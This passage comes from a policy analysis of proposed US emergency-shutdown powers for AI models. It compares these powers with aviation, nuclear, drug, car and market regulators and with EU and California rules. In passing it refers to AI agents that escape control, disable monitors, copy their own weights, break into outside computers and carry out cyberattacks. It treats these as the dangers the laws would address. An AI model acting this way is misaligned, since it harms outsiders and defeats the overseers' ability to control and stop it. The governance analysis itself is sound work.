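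A second objection is the major questions doctrine, applied in cases such as *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). When an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance, courts look for clear permission from Congress. This is a serious problem for officials who use an old trade law to shut down a chatbot. A statute that expressly authorizes shutdown orders would mostly solve it, which is a good reason to pass one. The objection could arise again if a secretary used the annual update to cover thousands of ordinary businesses that run agents.

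Courts will also decide for themselves what unclear words mean. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of courts accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. If Homeland Security thought that "other structured testing" didn't cover an agent that had escaped, a judge would not have to agree. Congress can still authorize an agency to define a term, but Lieu's draft doesn't do so for the terms describing covered incidents, which are the hardest to interpret.

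The Anthropic ruling suggests that *Loper Bright* may matter less in a national-security case. Steptoe reports that the judges resolved ambiguity in the government's favor because of security concerns, and asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable. Other judges may not do the same, so clear definitions would help both developers and the government.

Lieu's proposal could also be challenged for letting the Secretary impose fines after a hearing inside the department. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that people have a right to a jury trial when the government seeks civil penalties against them for securities fraud. The government could respond by citing a 1977 decision that let an agency fine employers for unsafe workplaces, since workplace safety seems closer to AI safety than securities fraud does. The FRONTIER Act avoids the question by requiring the Attorney General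 to sue for penalties in court.

### Why Congress can't easily make an agency independent

Supporters of a separate AI agency often want it to be free from presidential pressure. For about 90 years, Congress protected agencies from such pressure by creating commissions whose members the president could fire only for a good reason, such as neglecting their duties. The Supreme Court approved that arrangement in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

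On June 29, 2026, the Court voted six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* to overrule that decision. President Trump had removed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without citing any of the reasons the law required. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so the president must be able to remove the officials who use it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes a broad test, under which an agency uses executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties, for example by issuing binding rules, deciding cases or suing in the government's name.

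An AI commission that licensed models or ordered shutdowns would clearly fall within that test. Abdul El-Sayed's independent agency could therefore exist, but the president could probably fire its members for any reason. A president who wanted to keep a dangerous model online, or take a rival's safe model offline, could then replace any member who disagreed.

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition," which a new AI agency would lack. The Court also found that the administration had not let a governor argue her case before firing her, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor reasonably asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should get an exception,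 but the dissent had only three votes and doesn't help an AI commission.

Congress might try to protect a lower-ranking official, such as the FRONTIER Act's under secretary, from removal. The Court did not decide whether Congress can still restrict the removal of officials whom a department head appoints. Even if Congress can, protecting the under secretary would achieve little, because the under secretary only advises on emergency orders.

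A commission would still differ from a department in some useful ways. Several people would have to vote, members who disagreed could publish their reasons, and the Senate would have to confirm each member. Congress could also require a quorum, meaning a minimum number of members present, or a supermajority. With five members from two parties and a four-vote requirement, neither party could shut a company down on its own.

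But these rules could also prevent the agency from acting at all. Suppose a five-member commission needs three members for a quorum. A president who opposed shutdowns could fire three and leave their seats empty, and the commission then couldn't issue an order, however serious the danger. A better rule for emergencies would let the chair alone issue a temporary order and require a vote to extend it.

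The choice between a commission and a department therefore matters less for independence than it did before June. Judges are the most obvious officials who can still refuse a president without risking their jobs, so Anthropic's draft bill, which would make Commerce ask a federal judge to halt a model, looks more attractive after *Slaughter*.

### Safeguards that would answer the objections

Congress could meet most of these objections and still let officials act within hours. The trigger for a shutdown order should depend on what a system has done and what is likely to happen next. The law could require an official to show that the system had committed a listed act without permission, such as disabling a monitor, copying its weights or breaking into someone else's computer, and that serious harm was likely unless it stopped. The official wouldn't have to prove that the system had a goal or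 an intention. An act during a test would also count if it affected outsiders. A separate trigger could cover a model that hasn't done anything wrong but could help someone build a weapon, with a higher standard of proof because the danger is a prediction.

An order could then work like this:

1. The official issues an order for up to 72 hours, with a short written finding that sets out the evidence and explains why a milder measure wouldn't work.
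2. To extend it, the government must persuade a judge within those 72 hours that the danger is probably real. The company sees the unclassified evidence, and the judge reads the rest in private.
3. If the judge agrees, the order lasts up to 14 days. Each extension needs a new finding and stronger evidence.
4. The order ends early if the developer fixes the problem.

Congress already takes a similar approach to foreign intelligence. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the Attorney General can approve emergency surveillance without a court order but must apply to a judge for one within seven days.

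The main objection to this plan is that 72 hours may be too short to understand a complicated system, which is a reason to keep the first test modest. A judge could extend the order on good preliminary evidence while investigators studied the preserved model. Appointing a few judges in advance, with security clearances and technical advisers, would also save time.

The law should say that an order without written findings is void. Otherwise, officials may treat the findings as optional, and a court could excuse their omission as harmless. Another gap in the FRONTIER Act is that it requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has published methods for making one, but it never requires the Secretary to publish any. A secretary could therefore avoid the assessment by not publishing methods.

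Finally, the whole power should expire after perhaps five years unless Congress renews it. In *Slaughter*, Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that presidents would probably veto attempts to reduce their control over regulation, so Congress might need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to take a power back. An expiry date would remove that obstacle, but a deadlocked Congress could then let a useful power lapse.

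## How aviation, nuclear, drug and market regulators stop dangerous activity

Federal agencies already ground aircraft, close reactors and halt drug trials, often before the company has had a hearing. Their experience is useful for judging the AI bills, partly because officials with clear authority to stop an activity have sometimes waited too long to use it.

### Grounding the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. The agency can later ground every plane of that design, without first holding a hearing, if its administrator believes a safety emergency requires immediate action. Anyone affected has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

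On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people. Software responding to a faulty sensor had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. That December, FAA staff estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people.

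China grounded the model the next day, and European regulators followed on March 12. The FAA waited until March 13, after satellite data and wreckage had linked the two crashes. Its order let planes already in the air finish their flights, a simple version of the controlled stop that the AI bills mostly leave out. The FAA lifted the order on November 18, 2020, after Boeing changed the software.

The FAA could legally have acted in December, so the law did not cause the delay. The agency moved much faster on January 6, 2024, when it grounded 171 planes of a related model one day after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in flight, even though nobody had died.

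Aviation law also offers a fix for a weakness in Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which has the Secretary who issues an order decide the petition against it. When the FAA suspends an airline's or pilot's certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to object and gets a decision within five days, the same deadlines as in the House draft of Lieu's bill. But the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, makes that decision, and it can lift the order's immediate effect. Congress could keep Lieu's deadlines and have someone other than the Secretary decide the petition.

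### Closing a reactor

Companies need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build and run a reactor. The NRC can make an order effective immediately if public health or safety requires it, or if a violation was willful. On March 31, 1987, it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant did not restart until 1989.

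At Peach Bottom, the NRC relied on evidence of how the staff behaved. No accident had happened there, and the NRC did not have to estimate when one might. An AI regulator could often prove similar behavior more easily than an imminent catastrophe. For example, it might suspend a developer's tests because staff had dismissed a valid alarm, as OpenAI's staff did on June 27.

A nuclear company can ask a hearing board to lift an order's immediate effect if the order lacks "adequate evidence." The FRONTIER Act sets the same standard for its hearings.

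The NRC has also held back when it should have acted. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by December 31 for an inspection, but the agency let the plant run until mid-February. In March 2002, workers found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the company's finances had strongly influenced the delay. An official deciding whether to switch off an AI model that earns billions of dollars would face the same pressure.

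Reactors also show that something can remain dangerous after it is switched off. A reactor still produces about 6% of its full heat immediately after it shuts down, so it needs cooling for a long time. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake hit, but three of them melted down because the tsunami knocked out their cooling.

### Holding a drug trial

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates tests of new drugs as well as their sale. A company must send the agency its plan before trying a new drug on people, and can start after 30 days unless the FDA objects. The FDA can delay or suspend a trial by ordering a clinical hold, even by telephone. It can do so, for example, if the trial poses an unreasonable and significant risk to patients. Once the company has fully answered the FDA's concerns, the agency has 30 days to respond.

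Lieu's draft does almost the opposite by exempting tests. Drug regulators treat a drug trial as dangerous because they don't yet know what the drug will do. That reasoning also applies to a new AI model, and would have been a good reason to stop the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A sensible AI rule would exempt tests in a sealed environment and let an official halt a test that could reach outsiders.

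Clinical holds also show how hard it is to know when it is safe to restart. In July 2016 the FDA halted Juno Therapeutics' trial of a leukemia treatment after brain swelling had killed three patients. Juno blamed a chemotherapy drug it had added to the treatment, and within a week the FDA let the trial resume without that drug. In November two more patients suffered fatal brain swelling, and Juno later abandoned the treatment. OpenAI made a similar mistake in July when it resumed its cyber tests too early.

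The government has less direct control over drugs already on sale. The FDA generally can't order a recall of an ordinary prescription drug, although it can order recalls of food and medical devices. In April 2018 it issued its first mandatory food recall, against a Nevada company that had refused to withdraw kratom products after tests found salmonella in them. A food company is entitled to a hearing within two days of such an order. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer of a suspended model could wait up to 30 days after requesting a hearing.

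The health secretary can immediately suspend approval of a drug that poses an "imminent hazard." The department has apparently used this power only once, in July 1977, against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal buildup of acid in the blood. Patients got 90 days to switch treatments. A federal judge let the suspension stand and agreed that an imminent hazard didn't have to be a crisis. Commerce could cite that ruling if a developer argued that a risk was not "imminent" enough for the FRONTIER Act.

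### Recalling a car

The shutdown power Rep. Ted Lieu describes is closer to a car recall than to crash testing, the comparison he uses for his bill. In an August interview posted by his office, he said that the bill would not slow companies down as they build models, but that someone must be able to shut down a finished model with a catastrophic flaw. Crash tests measure a car's safety, often before anyone buys it, whereas Lieu's bill doesn't require any safety test.

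Car manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve cars before they go on sale. NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk, and the manufacturer can contest the order in federal court. Most manufacturers agree to a recall before NHTSA orders one.

The best precedent for AI is Tesla's recall of its Autopilot driver-assistance software. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 after Teslas had crashed into parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent most of them a software update. In April 2024, NHTSA began investigating whether the update worked, because updated cars had been in about 20 more crashes. Sending the update was easy, but neither Tesla nor NHTSA could quickly prove that it had fixed the problem.

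### Circuit breakers and Knight Capital

Stock exchanges halt trading automatically under rules approved by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading usually stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. These circuit breakers halted the market on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020. Nobody has to decide whether there is an emergency, and companies have little need to appeal because a short halt ends before a court could review it.

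But the thresholds have to be right. On January 4, 2016, China introduced circuit breakers that halted trading at 5% and closed the market early at 7%. They closed the market that day and again on January 7, and the authorities dropped them on January 8. Many traders had apparently rushed to sell before the next halt. An AI rule that stopped every agent after a few alarms could have a similar effect if customers rushed to finish risky jobs before the agents were stopped.

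Under the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, each broker with direct access to an exchange must have its own controls to block orders above preset financial limits and orders that look like mistakes. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these safeguards. The SEC doesn't approve each trading program, but it can punish a broker whose controls are inadequate.

Knight Capital, a large stock trading firm, broke that rule on August 1, 2012. The SEC found that a technician had copied new code to seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, which still held an old program. When the market opened, the new system accidentally activated the old program, and the server began sending orders without stopping.

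In about 45 minutes, Knight sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old program there too and made things worse. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in October 2013, after another firm had taken it over.

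This is the closest precedent for a runaway AI agent. As at OpenAI, staff had missed a warning and lost track of one copy of the software. A government order to stop could not have arrived in time, but a firm limit on the total value of trading orders could have stopped the losses within minutes. Developers and their customers could set similar limits on how much an agent can spend, how many outside machines it can contact or how many accounts it can create. Such limits work less well when the harm is hard to count, as when an agent reads one very sensitive file.

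### The stop powers side by side

| Regulator or bill | Trigger | Who decides | Approval beforehand | Review | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | Emergency affecting air safety | The administrator | Yes, of each design | Federal appeals court | 737 MAX, March 2019 |
| NRC | Danger to public health or safety, or a willful violation | The commission or its senior staff | Yes, a license | Hearing board, then the courts | Peach Bottom, March 1987 |
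| FDA clinical hold | Unreasonable risk to patients, among other grounds | FDA officials | The FDA has 30 days to object | FDA answers the company's response within 30 days | Juno, July 2016 |
| NHTSA recall | Defect posing an unreasonable safety risk | The agency | No | Federal district court | Tesla Autopilot, December 2023 |
| Circuit breaker | Market falls 7%, 13% or 20% | Nobody; it is automatic | No | None; most halts last 15 minutes | March 2020 |
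| Market access rule | Order exceeds a preset limit | The broker's own controls | No | SEC can punish weak controls | Knight Capital, August 2012 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A listed incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | No | The same Secretary; federal appeals court | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | No | Department hearing; district court after a final order | None |
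| Department of AI | A dangerous system | The new department | Yes | Unclear | None |

The FAA, the NRC and the FDA can all act before any incident has occurred, which Lieu's bill would not allow.

At existing regulators, the head or staff of a specialist agency usually decides whether to stop a dangerous activity, while both House bills give that decision to a cabinet secretary. The history of the imminent-hazard power suggests that a secretary may use such a power very rarely, but this is weak evidence because drug companies often withdraw a dangerous product under pressure.

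The existing regulators are also much bigger than anything the government has for AI. These are approximate figures for 2024. Several of the agencies lost staff in the cuts of 2025:

| Agency | Staff | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | 45,000, mostly in air traffic control | $20 billion |
| FDA | 19,000 | $7 billion |
| SEC | 5,000 | $2.1 billion |
| NRC | 2,800 | $940 million |
| NHTSA | 800 | $1.3 billion, much of it grants to states |

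CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, gets only $10 million a year. The NRC's budget came to about that much for each of the 94 commercial reactors in the United States in 2024, although the NRC has other work too. The NRC recovers most of its budget in fees from the companies it regulates.

### Where AI agents are different

The FAA could easily check that planes covered by its 2019 order stayed on the ground, because every airliner has a registration number and needs an airport. It knew that American airlines had 74 of them. An order to shut down an AI agent would be harder to enforce, because copies of a model's weights have no registration numbers and an agent can move to another server while officials are still looking for it.

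In *Building an Off Switch for AI* (2023), the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield argued that registration could help with the missing inventory. She proposed a national registry of powerful models and a law against selling, buying or giving away an unregistered one. The government could then cancel a dangerous model's registration. Customers would have to check the registry, much as employers check work permits, so the government wouldn't have to police every sale itself. At first, developers would only have to disclose information to the registry in confidence, such as details of training data, computing power, test results and safeguards. The government could add required tests later.

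Canceling a registration seems a good way to keep a dangerous model off the legal market, but it would not stop private copies and would do little about a research model that a company used only in its own tests. It would cover open-weight models, whereas Lieu said in his August interview that his bill as written would not affect them.

The FRONTIER Act also has a form of registration, but it applies to companies, and the bill does not clearly let the Commerce Department refuse or cancel a registration. In the House text, the penalty for a large developer that operates without registering is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. A company that had spent $1 billion on AI could treat that as a minor expense.

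Frequent updates are another problem. Boeing took 20 months to get its planes flying again with revised software, and an AI developer may change a model several times in that period. If every change needed a new review, companies would delay useful fixes. For medical devices that use AI, the FDA lets a manufacturer describe in advance what it plans to change and how it will test the changes, then make the approved changes without applying again. This approach is promising for predictable improvements, but it works less well when new training gives a general-purpose model an unexpected ability.

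A general-purpose model is also harder to judge than a product with one main use. The FDA can decide that a cancer drug's side effects are acceptable because the disease is worse. One AI model may help one customer write software and another find ways to attack it, so a regulator has no single benefit to weigh against the risk. Stopping the model would affect users who had nothing to do with the danger, unless the order covered only certain users or uses, as the FRONTIER Act allows.

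Officials also lack good measurements of the danger. Stock trading halts when the S&P 500 falls 7%, but there is no agreed number for how close an AI agent is to escaping control. Better measurement would help but would not be enough, since the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying even though it had an estimate of 15 crashes.

The regulator may also understand the technology less well than the company does. The FAA relied on Boeing employees for much of the MAX's certification, and in 2021 Boeing paid more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that two of its pilots had misled the agency about the software. The gap is probably wider in AI. The FAA has regulated aircraft for decades, while Hadfield warned in 2023 that governments could not see what AI companies were building.

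The SEC's market access rule is the better precedent for a fast-moving agent, because it requires companies to set limits before anything goes wrong. Aviation regulation is a better guide when a flaw affects every copy of a model and officials have days to respond. For new models with unknown abilities, Congress should look to the FDA's control over testing.

### AI laws already in force or on the way

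The European Commission's power under the EU's AI Act to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model comes closest to a general shutdown power. The law defines recalling an AI system to include disabling its use, so a recall could amount to a shutdown within Europe. The Commission can also evaluate a model and, if it has serious and well-supported concerns about a risk across the EU, require the developer to reduce that risk.

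If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is $1.2 billion, equal to 60 days of the largest fines under Lieu's bill. But the Commission will probably evaluate the model and talk to the company first, so the power is better suited to a persistent danger than to an attack in progress.

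In the United States, no state official can order a frontier model to shut down. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Violators can be fined up to $1 million, but the law gives the state no emergency power over their models.

New York's RAISE Act also relies on published safety plans, incident reports and fines. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. Illinois' SB 315, which requires outside audits, does not appear to give anyone a shutdown power.

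California may soon go further. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, signed two AI bills. SB 813 lets the state recognize independent organizations to assess AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors. He then issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which criticized "inaction by Congress" and asked for recommendations on a kill switch by November 16. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* explained that the order did not require one.

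Assessments under the new laws won't start quickly. California has until May 2027 to publish its criteria for the independent organizations and until December 2027 to finish key work on the registry, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

On November 18 Newsom published recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they would also let it limit the use of AI to design new AI models. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the state would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control before ordering a shutdown. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked, lift the order once the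 danger had passed, and then investigate what had gone wrong.

A developer could immediately ask a court to suspend the order, a clear improvement on the FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary review. The trigger is also broader, because losing control of an agent could be enough without proof of a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It is less clear whether the state could act before a company refuses to contain its system. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the power applies when a company refuses. Waiting for a refusal would be fairer to a cooperative company, but it would waste time if the company did not understand what its agents were doing.

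Other recommendations address problems that appeared in July. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days and show that they could shut down their models. If the takeover of OpenAI's internal service on July 5 had counted as a critical incident, the state would have received a report by July 7, the day OpenAI restarted its cyber tests.

The panel also suggested that state officials might assign auditors to developers. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to keep good relations with AI companies, so state assignment seems worthwhile even though developers could no longer choose their auditors.

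These recommendations have no legal force. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7, and a new governor, Xavier Becerra, will soon decide whether to sign them. The state is also using existing law. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents in the same week as Newsom's announcement.

The FRONTIER Act could leave California with a shutdown power but weaken the state audits and incident reports that would help officials decide when to use it. Its preemption clause covers those audits and reports but doesn't mention emergency shutdowns, and its exclusive emergency procedure binds only federal officials. A developer could still argue that a state shutdown order conflicted with federal law. If Congress wants states to have this power, it should say so and ensure they receive the same reports as Commerce.

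The British government has turned down calls for an AI kill switch for now, Hale (2026) reported on September 14, 2026, in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. In the full headline, those systems come from the United States, which points to a limit on British law. Britain could block a model's use at home, but it could not easily stop one running on American servers. Congress can't rely on the same argument, because many of the leading developers are American companies that have to obey its laws.
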